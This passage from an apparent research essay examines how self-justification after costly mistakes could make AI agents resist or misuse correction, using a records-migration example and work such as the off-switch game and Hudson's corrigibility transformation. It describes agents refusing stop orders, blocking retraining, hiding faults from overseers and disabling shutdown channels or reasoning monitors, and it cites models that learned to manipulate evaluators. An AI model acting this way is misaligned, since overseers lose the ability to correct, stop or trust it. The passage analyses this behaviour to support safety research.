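Even an agent with a high γ will accept the order in some circumstances, such as when somebody else made the first choice. If the IT director picked the vendor and the agent had no say, the agent never had the option of not starting. Stopping is then the best it could have done, so it has no regret to reduce and accepts at any γ below 1. A company could use this by letting a new agent, which had no part in the choice, decide whether to stop. The prediction is less clear if the agent recommended the vendor and the director approved. In the model, a choice is either the agent's own or not, and the result depends on which options the agent believes it had.

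The agent will also accept a correction if the evidence of error holds under every rationale. Suppose a buyer has signed a contract to pay exactly 180 for the finished system. No higher value is believable, so continuing only adds 20 to the agent's regret. Few software projects have such a contract, but a company can partly achieve the same effect by writing down beforehand what would count as failure. If that limits the believable value to 220, the agent refuses only when γ is above 1/2, even if it has already spent 800.

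Alternatively, the correction can come with an acceptable excuse. The head of operations might say that the failed attempt was worthwhile because the company learned which of its records are faulty. If the agent can believe that this lesson is worth e, up to c, its regret from stopping falls by e and the threshold rises to 20/(20 + c − e). With c at 100, an excuse worth 80 raises the threshold from 1/6 to 1/2. An excuse worth 100 raises it to 1, so the agent never refuses.

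But the excuse will also affect the agent's later choices, and an agent that has come to value failed migrations for their lessons may start another too readily. If the choice was a good bet on the evidence the agent had, it may be better to tell it so. Strictly, this changes nothing in the formula, which measures regret in hindsight. However, Eyster and colleagues apply the theory only to mistakes that seem foreseeable afterwards, so an agent that accepts it could not have foreseen the mistake may have no urge to justify itself.

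Finally, γ may simply be small. Below 1/11, the agent accepts this order without any help from the way people arrange the task.

### An agent that defers too much

Rationalization can also make an agent too easy to correct. Suppose that on Monday the head of operations mistakenly orders a stop. The agent obeys without mentioning that it has found an add-on that would have fixed the fault, and the company loses 100. The agent's silence saved her time and avoided an argument, but that was worth only 20. On Friday she gives another mistaken order, on a different project, and silence would cost the company 30, so the agent ought to speak up.

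To justify its silence on Monday, the AI has to believe that deferring without comment is worth at least 100. But if it believes that, it can't justify speaking up on Friday to prevent a loss of 30. Speaking up would leave it with a regret of at least 70, whatever value it assigns to deference. If it stays silent, it has no regret and loses only 10 in material utility. It therefore stays silent when 70γ is greater than 10(1 − γ), which means γ is above 1/8.

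This is Theorem 5.2 applied to deference instead of effort. An overseer who measured corrigibility by obedience alone would rate this agent highly, but she would be making decisions without facts she needed and the agent had. Under the definition in Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent must also not deceive the people in charge of it. The same mechanism can also work the other way, making an agent that wrongly pressed on with Monday's project too ready to resist on Friday. A high γ therefore makes an agent likely to repeat whichever error it made first, rather than resistant in general.

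### Justifying the past to someone else

Eyster and colleagues also apply their formula to an agent with no wish to justify itself. In this version, an employee has some influence over the criteria a boss uses to reward past performance. Material utility is the boss's default criterion, the rationales are other criteria the boss would find acceptable, and γ is the employee's degree of influence. Eyster and colleagues claim that this employee makes the same choices as a private rationalizer. They credit the organizational researcher Barry Staw with observing in 1980 that judging people on their past performance can create perverse incentives.

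The two agents behave identically if the boss measures the employee's shortfall under each criterion and then averages the shortfalls. But in the paper's formula, the boss blends the criteria first and then measures a single shortfall, which gives a different answer in the records case. With c at 100 and γ at 1/8, a private rationalizer stops, because γ is below its threshold of 1/6. An employee who gets the boss to mix in a value of 400, with a weight of 1/8, raises the official value of the finished system from 180 to 207.5. Finishing then leaves a shortfall of 92.5, compared with 100 for stopping, so the employee continues.

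With these figures, blending gives a threshold of 1/11 whenever the agent has lost anything, regardless of how much. An experiment that varied only the amount already spent could therefore miss an agent of this type.

Developers train many language models under somewhat similar conditions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI used language models as graders in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. These graders read transcripts and produced scores that fed into the reward. A transcript of a long task could contain a mistake, the model's explanation of it, and the decision to stop or continue, and the grader would judge all three together.

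Models can also learn to influence whoever judges them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users and found that they reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave well with the rest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Training that rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test had fewer such side effects, as one would expect if models learn to persuade only when persuasion can earn reward.

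*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changing what an evaluator values, as distinct from misleading the evaluator about the facts. In its example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step towards this at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further step at +100, so the total rating is positive over three or more steps. He rates each step only once, by the preferences he has at the time, so changing him cannot improve the score of an old mistake. The employee's incentive arises when a judge scores the whole course of action at the end, by the standards the judge has by then.

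Fixing the criteria at the start would remove that incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can lock in preferences the person would later have questioned. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because the user endorsed them at the outset. Written criteria can also be vague, which makes a past choice easier to defend even when the criteria haven't changed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that satisfy the literal wording of a scoring guide while violating its meaning.

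*RLHS* (2025) is compatible with Staw, though its recommendation to judge in hindsight seems to contradict him. It argues that immediate approval depends on people's predictions, which the AI system may have distorted, and that showing evaluators simulated consequences generally reduces the problem. Hindsight corrects the evaluator's facts, but the employee in the theory tries to change the standards used to judge them, so an evaluator who can see the duplicate records piling up may still accept the claim that duplicates never mattered.

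The analogy is weaker after training, because the employee expects a reward for the current project, while a deployed language model typically acts on habits that earlier rewards strengthened. To learn to resist correction, the model would need training tasks in which it made a serious mistake, learned of it, chose what to do next and was then scored by a grader it could sway. The experiments on approval make this plausible, but they concern winning approval in general, not obeying a stop order after a serious mistake.

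### How much depends on γ and the rationales

None of this shows that any AI system has a γ above zero. A language model with a γ of zero could still refuse a stop order because its goal is to finish the task, or because it is continuing a text that argues for finishing. The pattern is not universal even in people, and Eyster and colleagues cite four studies that found no sunk-cost effect.

The range of rationales is just as uncertain. A language model can write a defence of almost any preference. If it could also act on any of those preferences, it could adopt the stoic view that all outcomes are equally good, and it would then accept every stop order in the records case, as long as γ was below 1. But if the stoic view were unavailable and the language model could believe that the finished system was worth 2,180, the threshold after a very large loss would fall from 1/11 to 1/100. Asking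 a language model to list its justifications won't settle which case applies, because it may list some that would never change what it does.

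## Forward-looking reasons to resist correction or to welcome it

In the records case, an agent with a γ of zero ignores the $80,000 already spent. It may still refuse correction, because correction changes what the agent will do next, and the agent judges that change by its current goals.

Suppose the company trained the agent to complete migrations and now wants to retrain it to care about usable records. The agent expects to complete nine of its next ten migrations if nobody changes it, but only six after retraining, because the retrained version would abandon those that would leave records unusable. The company wants this result, but the agent's current goal counts only completed migrations, so the agent treats retraining as a loss of three, regardless of whether the new goal is better. Soares and colleagues built their account of corrigibility around this problem. In 2016, Tom Everitt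 and colleagues analysed agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent that foresees the effects of such a change and scores them by its current goal has no reason to make it. But if the agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have by then, it would adopt one that is trivially easy to satisfy.

The strength of this incentive is disputed. Clark (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Veto Variable*, traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who held that agents with very different final goals would all tend to protect those goals. The philosopher Gallow replied that an agent with randomly selected desires would merely be biased towards preserving them, and would have no bias towards survival. If he is right, the general case for expecting resistance is stronger for retraining than for shutdown. Clark answers that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown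 makes success less likely whatever the general biases are, but concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size.

Resistance can also be hidden. As Clark points out, an agent can, without harming anyone, make people less likely to use their power to override it. In the records case, it could do this by becoming the only one who understands how the two half-filled databases fit together.

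### Goals that have already shifted

This reasoning doesn't depend on where the agent's present goals came from, so it seems to apply equally to an agent that has adapted its goals to its past. The agent in the simplified records case, with a γ of 1/2, has spent 100 and could finish a system worth 180 for another 200. If it avoids regret by claiming the system is worth 300, it acts as if the value were 240, the average of the honest and claimed values. Finishing then looks like a gain of 40, though it is really a loss of 20. If the developer offers retraining that would restore the honest value and lead to a rollback, the agent expects to lose the apparent gain of 40, so it blocks the retraining. It now protects a preference that began as an excuse as it would any other goal. Showing the agent how the preference arose may not help either, because the agent uses that preference to decide whether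 its origin matters.

One could also argue that an agent whose goals follow its actions has no reason to resist correction, because it has no stable goals to protect. Its enthusiasm for the migration appeared only after it chose the vendor and will last only while that choice needs defending. On this argument, the overseer only has to complete the rollback. Once the records are back in the old database, the agent will find reasons why the rollback was right, especially if it carried out the order itself and so has a new action to justify.

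The forum post *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* describes the question of why a rational agent would agree to new goals as an academic puzzle with little practical importance, because reasoning rests on simpler mechanisms through which others can change an agent's values. Adults shape toddlers' values without first persuading them, and similarly, a developer can change a language model's parameters without its agreement.

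Both arguments are inferences from theory, and they mostly apply at different times. The first applies until the correction is complete, because the agent still chooses by its shifted goals. Afterwards, the agent in the formal model gains nothing by defending a migration it has abandoned. A correction should therefore last if the overseer can carry it out alone, but it may never begin if it needs the agent's cooperation.

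The second argument also overstates how much the goals change. In Eyster and colleagues' model, material utility never changes and always has a weight of 1 − γ. This helps the overseer in the records case, because stopping gives the agent more material utility. It hurts her if she wants to change the material utility itself, because the agent then has the ordinary reason to protect it. An agent with no fixed goals would be easier to correct, but the correction might last only until its next costly choice.

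### The off-switch game

A forward-looking agent can also have reasons to welcome correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows what the action is worth to her, and switching off is worth zero.

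A rational human allows the action when it is worth more than zero to her and stops it when it is worth less, so a robot that waits for her decision gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be worth either more or less than zero. They compare this to the principle that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

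Waiting carries no penalty in their basic game, but in practice it usually causes delay and takes up someone's time. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −20, the human always judges it correctly, and asking her reduces the payoff by 2. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) and asking is worth 10p − 2.

| Belief that the action is good | Act at once | Ask and wait | Switch off |
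|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, before any bad news | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5, after honest news of a mistake | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.95, after self-justification | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

At first, asking is better than acting by 4. After the robot learns that its earlier work contained a mistake, asking is better by 8. Discovering a mistake therefore gives an honest agent more reason to defer. But an agent with an expensive choice to defend may persuade itself that the probability is 0.95 and act without asking. If the honest probability is still 0.5, the human is worse off by 8 on average than if the agent had asked.

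The argument for deference depends on the agent's doubt, and self-justification removes that doubt. The agent can still want exactly what the human wants and have no objection to being switched off, but it no longer expects to learn anything from her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's belief as subjective, so the robot's decision depends on the doubt it has, even if it should have more.

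In this example, the robot asks as long as p is between 0.2 and 0.9. The upper limit exists only because asking reduces the payoff. Without that reduction, a robot with p = 0.95 would still ask, since asking would be worth 9.5 and acting only 8.5. If asking reduced the payoff by 0.5, the upper limit would be 0.975. Making it easy for an agent to pause and consult someone is therefore a partial defence against self-justification, though it does nothing once the agent is completely certain.

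Clark calls an agent settled if it expects an override neither to provide evidence that its goal is wrong nor to fix its errors in pursuing that goal. An agent that justifies its earlier choices could become certain of its goal, for example by deciding that duplicates never mattered, or of its competence, by deciding that it would have noticed any serious fault. Clark accepts that agents uncertain about their objectives may prefer to defer, and that nobody has established how common settled agents are.

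### When the human is wrong

The off-switch result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer its passenger an off switch. They prove that a robot with no doubt about what the human wants should wait only if she is perfectly rational. For intermediate cases, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

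$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by a measure of how closely the human's permission tracks the action's real value. The second term multiplies the size of the robot's best estimate by the chance that the human overrules the robot. If the first term is larger, the robot waits.

An agent that justifies its past may become more certain, which lowers σ², and more optimistic, which raises μ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot both changes for a rational human and find that each weakens the incentive to wait, although neither makes it negative. If the human makes mistakes, the incentive can become negative. Suppose that in the earlier example asking is free, but the human gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The robot should then ask only if p is below about 0.947, so a belief of 0.95 is just enough for it to act alone.

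The agent could also become less deferential by lowering its estimate of how often she is right. At a p of 0.85, it would stop asking once it thought she was wrong more than about 26% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting for a human whose decisions are unrelated to the value of its action.

A designer can reduce this problem by having the agent ask people only questions that they can answer reliably, such as whether to approve one small step. But the agent must then ask more questions, and one that asked permission to copy each record would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In their simulations, the excess uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows as it has more options to choose from. They advise representing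 uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

The game also has only one round. Over many rounds, an agent told to switch off might reasonably ignore the order and propose something better. The designer can address this by giving the human a separate way to reject a plan without switching the agent off. If she still switches it off, the agent can infer that she thinks no other proposal is worth waiting for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, investigate for itself and decide later.

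### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017) raises a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system works out what a person wants from the person's behaviour. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL. Carey asks what happens if the programmers make an error in the part of the system that interprets what it learns.

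In his example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so that the system values the action at either 2 or 54. The faulty system takes the action whatever the human tells it, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The human loses 50 in half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can't make up for this, because the human gains at most 2 in each.

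Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty system has no reason to obey it. Carey tries several repairs:

- Hard-wiring the system to obey the switch works, with an expected value of 0.9, until the system finds a route on which the human can't use the switch.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy system shut down, so the human gains nothing.
- Paying the system whatever it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

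The system Carey describes has a faulty reward function from the start and never recovers, because it interprets all new evidence through that function. Self-justification could produce a similar error later, in an agent that passed every test before release.

Carey and Everitt later listed four conditions that together guarantee that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. The agent must be able to shut down, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. The human's decision may depend only on what the agent has also observed and on one hidden variable, and the agent must know the value of that variable from its observations. These conditions are hard to meet even for an honest agent, since they could fail if the head of operations relies on a budget forecast that the agent has not seen.

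A related objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference, concerns an agent that has learned everything it can. If the agent has no doubt left, it learns nothing new from the human's order. That is harmless if it has learned her preferences correctly. But an agent that has wrongly concluded that the company cares most about the new interface could interpret an order to roll back as timidity.

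Defenders of the approach reply that every method fails if someone builds it wrongly, and that designers can include many possible models of human behaviour to keep the agent from becoming certain too easily. They also doubt that strict corrigibility is desirable, since an assistant that asks only when it is unsure may be more useful than one that always asks. These are reasonable replies to the problem of design errors, but they are less reassuring about self-justification, because an agent that considers many models may favour the one that makes its past look best.

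### Turner's incoherence result

If designers can't rely on an agent's doubt, they could try to give it goals that lead it to accept correction even when it is confident. AI safety researcher Alex Turner analysed a toy world that shows why this is difficult. An agent has ten steps and cares only about which of three places, A, B or C, it ends at. At the start, it can disable its overseer's control and go to any of the three. Otherwise, the overseer takes over and steers it to A.

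If the agent values the three places differently, it can accept correction without loss only when A is its favourite. A is the favourite in one in three of the ways to assign three different values to the places, and in one in n of the ways with n places. Correction is of little use if the agent accepts it only when it already wanted to go where the correction sends it. An overseer who may need to send the agent to any of the three places needs it to accept all three corrections. To lose nothing by accepting any of them, the agent must value all the places equally, and then it has no goal to pursue.

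Making the agent value a place more if it arrived there through correction solves only part of this problem. If every corrected outcome ranks above every uncorrected one, the agent never disables the control, but in a world where the overseer would normally leave it alone, it has an incentive to manipulate her into correcting it. Turner concludes that no fixed ranking of final outcomes, of the kind that standard utility theory assumes, produces the right behaviour in both worlds.

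His result assumes that the overseer's correction doesn't depend on the situation. If it does, more agents will find some correction that suits them, but they will also have more reason to influence which one they get. Turner later added a warning that it is a mistake to treat reward functions as goals, because rewards shape a system during training but don't specify its goals. The one-in-three fraction is therefore not an estimate of how many trained models would accept correction.

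The result does not carry over directly to preferences that depend on the agent's own history. Turner's agent ranks final outcomes, while a self-justifying agent's ranking also depends on what it did first. In principle, history-dependence could even help, because an agent with preferences about whole histories could prefer a correction the overseer chose freely to one the agent provoked, even when both lead to the same outcome. A self-justifying agent's history-dependence does not help in this way. The agent values finishing the migration more because it started it, whether or not the overseer gave her order freely.

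Turner sees more promise in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, preventing the shutdown changes that ability greatly and brings a large penalty. The agent's preferences therefore depend on how its world works, so they need not follow the usual fixed ranking. The method sometimes makes an agent leave its off switch alone, but Turner does not consider it a solution.

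### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes an existing goal and constructs a version that accepts updates. It has four steps:

1. The designer gives the agent a free way to refuse updates. Each action now comes in two versions, one that rejects any update sent through an approved channel and one that accepts it.
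2. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action. This reward is a prediction of how much the action would achieve for the original goal over the whole future.
3. The prediction assumes that the agent refuses updates, whichever version of the action it takes.
4. Accepting updates earns a small fixed bonus.

Suppose an agent is copying records and is likely to receive a stop order. It can keep copying, or it can first disable the channel through which stop orders arrive. The values below are invented, and the bonus is set to 1.

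| Action | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | Transformed goal, refusing | Transformed goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue copying | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Silence the channel, then continue | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by continuing and refusing any order to stop. If the developer bans refusal, the agent blocks the channel instead, because that yields 9 rather than 1. Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by continuing and accepting the order if one arrives. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the method, explains that being able to refuse without penalty removes any reason to give something up to avoid updates, and the reward then removes any reason to refuse.

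Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until an update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The performance claim assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. The agent also lets people interrupt it partway through an action. An extended version covers any agents the agent creates, provided the designer can identify which actions would create non-corrigible ones.

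Hudson tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles that could trigger a shutdown, one through an approved channel and the other through an unapproved one. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the approved shutdown in 89% to 92% of training runs, which is near the maximum because the signal arrived only 90% of the time. None of the other four designs accepted it in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse instead pushed a button to disable the approved signal in 62.5% of runs in one setting and about 80% in another.

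In the second world, agents collected fruit, and some fruit triggered an update that would make them more selective. The transformed agents accepted the update in about 95% to 98% of test runs, compared with about 5% for the standard design. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted them almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but in only 74% of runs when it was scarce.

A third experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it noticed the cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal, though the models kept cheating about as often as before. This pattern fits the theory, which leaves the original goal intact. But the prompt also included an explicit instruction not to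 disable the monitor, so the models may only have been following that instruction.

The transformation can still work despite some kinds of self-justification. Hudson's proofs cover goals that don't place value on which goal the agent has. Such a goal can still refer to a record of past actions, so the original goal could include a wish to have been right. If this wish raises the value of continuing from 10 to 30, it does so whether or not the agent accepts correction, and accepting still scores higher, 31 to 30. The agent would continue a bad migration for too long, but it would stop when told to.

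The method is more vulnerable if the agent's earlier mistake involved the channel for corrections. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so. Suppose the agent once silenced the channel because of false alarms and later learned that this was a mistake. To justify having silenced it, the agent comes to value a quiet channel at 3. Silencing the channel and accepting updates is now worth 13, compared with 11 for continuing and accepting them, so the agent silences it again. Carey's last repair fails for much the same reason, since it also depends on the agent losing something through avoidance.

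Self-justification might also alter the transformed goal. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to choose an action in order to change its goal, because it receives its reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. But the proof covers only deliberate changes. An agent that refused an update and later came to believe it was right to refuse might stop valuing the bonus for accepting updates, without having chosen to change its goal. Making the agent short-sighted does not solve this problem, because the agent would still be concerned with its past.

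### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms proposes training a model to be corrigible and giving it no other goal, not even harmlessness or moral values. Other approaches usually treat corrigibility as a constraint on a goal such as improving the world, and Harms argues that this goal gives the model reasons to resist shutdown. He also thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple idea that a model could learn as a whole, and that trying to assemble it from a list of separate rules is hopeless.

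Harms's ideal agent actively helps the people in charge of it to understand it and to decide freely whether to change it or shut it down. It values its relationship with them rather than any particular state of the world, so Turner's argument about rankings of final outcomes does not directly apply. A research agenda for the proposal describes experiments on how a model should keep track of what these people want, for example through the conversation, standing instructions or further training.

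An agent whose only goal is corrigibility would have no values of its own that could lead it to oppose a harmful order. Hudson warns that corrigibility in general would let someone redirect an AI system from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests, so it matters who controls the approved channels for correction. The behavior of an agent with no other goal would depend entirely on who controls them.

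An agent whose only goal is corrigibility might be unusually good at accepting correction after an expensive failure. If the head of operations approved the migration with accurate information, starting it was consistent with that goal, even though the project failed. The agent has no mistake to justify when she stops it. This advantage disappears if the agent has made a mistake about corrigibility. Suppose it left the duplicates out of a report because they seemed minor, and she would have cancelled the project if she had known about them. To justify the omission, the agent could adopt a view of corrigibility under which overseers don't need such details. An agent that also cared about the company's records would still have a reason to report the next fault, but this one might not.

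Some people hope that a nearly corrigible agent would help them find and remove its remaining flaws. But the agent would first have to recognize them as flaws, and self-justification makes that hardest when it has already acted on them.

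## When standing by an earlier choice is rational

Economists and philosophers have described several circumstances in which past costs are a reasonable guide to what to do next, so an agent that wants to continue an expensive project after bad news isn't necessarily making excuses for it. They argue against the standard view that only avoidable costs should count, which Steele (1996) sets out in a critique of the philosopher Robert Nozick.

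### Working out one's reasons from what one paid

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, accept this view for an investor with a perfect memory, but they model one who may forget. He first estimates what a project is worth and learns what it will cost to begin. By the time he learns what it will cost to finish, he has forgotten his estimate and remembers only the first payment. A doctoral student can be in this position if he has no record of why he enrolled but knows that he has spent five years on the degree.

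The amount an investor paid to start a project can be evidence of its value, because someone who paid a lot must have expected the project to be worth a lot. Suppose projects are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 200, and finishing one costs 20 on average but occasionally far more. An investor who expects to finish whatever he starts will begin a project only if it is worth at least the starting cost plus 20.

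| Starting cost | Lowest value worth starting | Average value of the projects he starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 80 | 100 | 150 |

If finishing turns out to cost 130, the forgetful investor should finish if he paid 80 to start and give up if he paid 20. Baliga and Ely prove that a higher starting cost also favors finishing when the investor foresees that he might give up, provided the starting cost is unrelated to the project's value. They call this the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding despite knowing it would be unprofitable.

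Past costs can also be a reason to stop. If high early costs suggest high later costs, the investor should become less willing to continue. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect. In a survey they cite, petroleum geologists were less likely to support further exploration the more dry wells a company had already drilled.

Baliga and Ely tested the theory with a simple investment game in which the starting and finishing costs were unrelated. When participants could see all the relevant information, they were less likely to finish a project that had cost more to start. When they had to remember the project's profit, they were roughly 20–30 percent more likely to finish after a high starting cost than after a low one. The second result supports the theory. The theory doesn't predict the first result, because an investor who remembers everything should ignore the starting cost. Baliga and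 Ely suggest that people have learned to treat a high starting cost as a warning of overruns and apply that lesson even where it doesn't hold.

The theory also fails if the cost rises only after the choice. Suppose the investor began at a quoted price of 20 and the bill later grew to 80. He would have started any project worth at least 40, so the average is still 120 and he can infer nothing about his forgotten estimate from the larger bill. Eyster and colleagues point out that people respond to such costs anyway. In an experiment by Arkes and Blumer, theatre customers had already said they wanted a season ticket when some of them received an unexpected discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays, although the discount was unrelated to how keen they had been. Forgetting therefore explains only some sunk-cost behaviour, and rationalization may explain the rest.

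An AI agent would resemble the forgetful investor if it took over the records migration and could see the accounts but not the original comparison of vendors. The $80,000 would then be some evidence that its predecessor had expected a lot from the new system, unless the money was spent on overruns. The company could remove this reason for persisting by giving the agent the original forecast, or by telling it what the finished system is now worth given the duplicates, because the agent would then have no need to infer the old forecast.

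### Looking competent

Persistence can also protect a reputation. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first, he exaggerates how much he knows. Later, he becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change his investments in response to new information.

Changing course can damage a manager's reputation, as a simpler example shows. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers back a bad project 20% of the time, and the others do so 60% of the time. If only managers with bad projects cancel them, an employer who sees a cancellation should estimate a 25% chance that the manager is able. If every manager with a bad project continues instead, the employer learns nothing and the estimate stays at 50%. A manager who cares enough about his career will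 therefore keep a bad project going, even though the employer bears the loss.

This explanation only works if the audience can't see how good the original decision was. An employer who knew exactly what the manager knew at the time would have no need to judge him by the result. In practice, though, showing his reasoning may not stop people from doing so. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Doody cites studies in which people judged decisions by their outcomes even when they were fully informed about how the decisions had been made. Reputation also can't explain why someone would persist when nobody else will ever find out, whereas Eyster and colleagues think people rationalize in private too.

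### Three philosophical defences

*Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) describes someone who has paid $400 for a concert ticket but feels tired on the day and would have a better evening at home. Many people would go anyway. Nozick argued that this habit can be useful. Someone who expects to be lazy on Saturday can buy a ticket on Friday, knowing that his dislike of wasting the money would make him go. People buy expensive gym memberships for the same reason.

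The usual reply is that a reason to have a habit is not a reason to act on it. The habit helps on Friday, when it makes the plan credible, but by Saturday the money is gone and the tired person would still have a better evening at home. According to Doody, this is largely why Steele rejects Nozick's argument. A practical difficulty is that a commitment strong enough to overcome temptation can also prevent someone from acting on what they have learned. Having bought the ticket discourages staying home with a fever just as much as staying home out of laziness.

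Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), argues that a later action can change what an earlier one achieved. The Marginal Revolution post *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who wants other people's sacrifices for a valuable cause not to have been in vain. A scientist who completes a dead colleague's research can't recover the colleague's lost hours, but she can make them contribute to a discovery. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) notes that Kelly is more concerned to defend actions usually described as honouring sunk costs than to defend honouring sunk costs as such. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a person's investment isn't sunk while they can still change what it contributes to their life as someone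 who pursues goals over time.

Kelly's argument works only if continuing can still achieve what the sacrifice was for. It does not support the Irish Republican Army leader, because further deaths in a hopeless campaign would not have redeemed the earlier ones. In the records case, the company spent the $80,000 to remove duplicates. Finishing the migration would not do that, so it would not redeem the money.

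Doody's own defence is that standing by an earlier choice can hide from others that it turned out badly. In his example, someone has bought a $100 opera ticket but would now rather stay at home. Staying at home would make it obvious that she would have done better not to buy the ticket. Going hides this, because other people can't tell that she would rather be at home. Someone who was given the ticket by mistake in place of $100 in change has no such reason to go, since she never chose to buy it. A camper who rented a raincoat and got sunshine has no such reason to wear it either, because everyone can see the weather and wearing the coat would only draw attention to the wasted money. Like the model of Eyster and colleagues, Doody's account requires both that the person made the earlier choice and that a believable story excuses it.

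Doody argues that people have good reason to care about such stories, because they depend on cooperation and others prefer partners who seem predictable and successful. He suggests that social evolution turned this concern into a desire people have for its own sake, much as they like sweet things even when the sweetener has no calories. He thinks it is reasonable for someone with this desire to act on it.

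One objection is that she is then acting on her desire for a flattering story, not on the sunk cost. By analogy, if unused opera tickets exploded, everyone with a ticket would have an excellent reason to go, but that reason would have nothing to do with the ticket's price. Doody replies that in his example the sunk cost is much more closely connected to her reason for going, because the money she spent is what makes staying at home look bad. He adds that if "honouring sunk costs" means caring only about the lost money, it is doubtful that anyone ever does it.

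This reply may save the opera-goer from the charge of fallacy, but only if she wants to hide her failures. Doody accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make as much money as possible. A company would also have little reason to put an agent with this desire in charge of its records, because an agent that hides its failures is not corrigible.

### Options that an agent can't rank

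An agent can have a reason to consider its past even if it remembers everything and doesn't care how it looks to others. This happens when its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. An agent is indifferent between two options if it regards each as at least as good as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it regards neither as at least as good as the other.

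A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent or undecided. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will prefer either one if it comes with an extra cent. But someone who can't decide whether to be a lawyer or a musician will probably still be undecided if the lawyer's salary rises by $100 a year.

Suppose an agent is choosing between three databases:

- Old is the existing database, with every record intact.
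- New has much better search but a less reliable history.
- Old-minus is the existing database with last week's records missing.

The agent prefers Old to Old-minus. It has a preferential gap between New and each of the others, because a week of missing records isn't enough to settle such a difficult comparison.

The agent starts with Old, and someone offers New in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer Old to New, so it may accept. Someone then offers to swap New for Old-minus, and it may accept this too. If it does, it ends up with Old-minus when it could have kept Old, which it prefers, even though neither swap went against its preferences.

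The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Old, it must refuse Old-minus and keep New. A second agent has the same preferences but started with New and never had the chance to keep Old, so it may accept Old-minus. Both agents have New and receive the same offer, but they may respond differently because their histories differ.

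A rationalizing agent's choices can also depend on options it turned down earlier, but an agent following this rule doesn't change what it values, and the rule prevents a loss instead of causing one.

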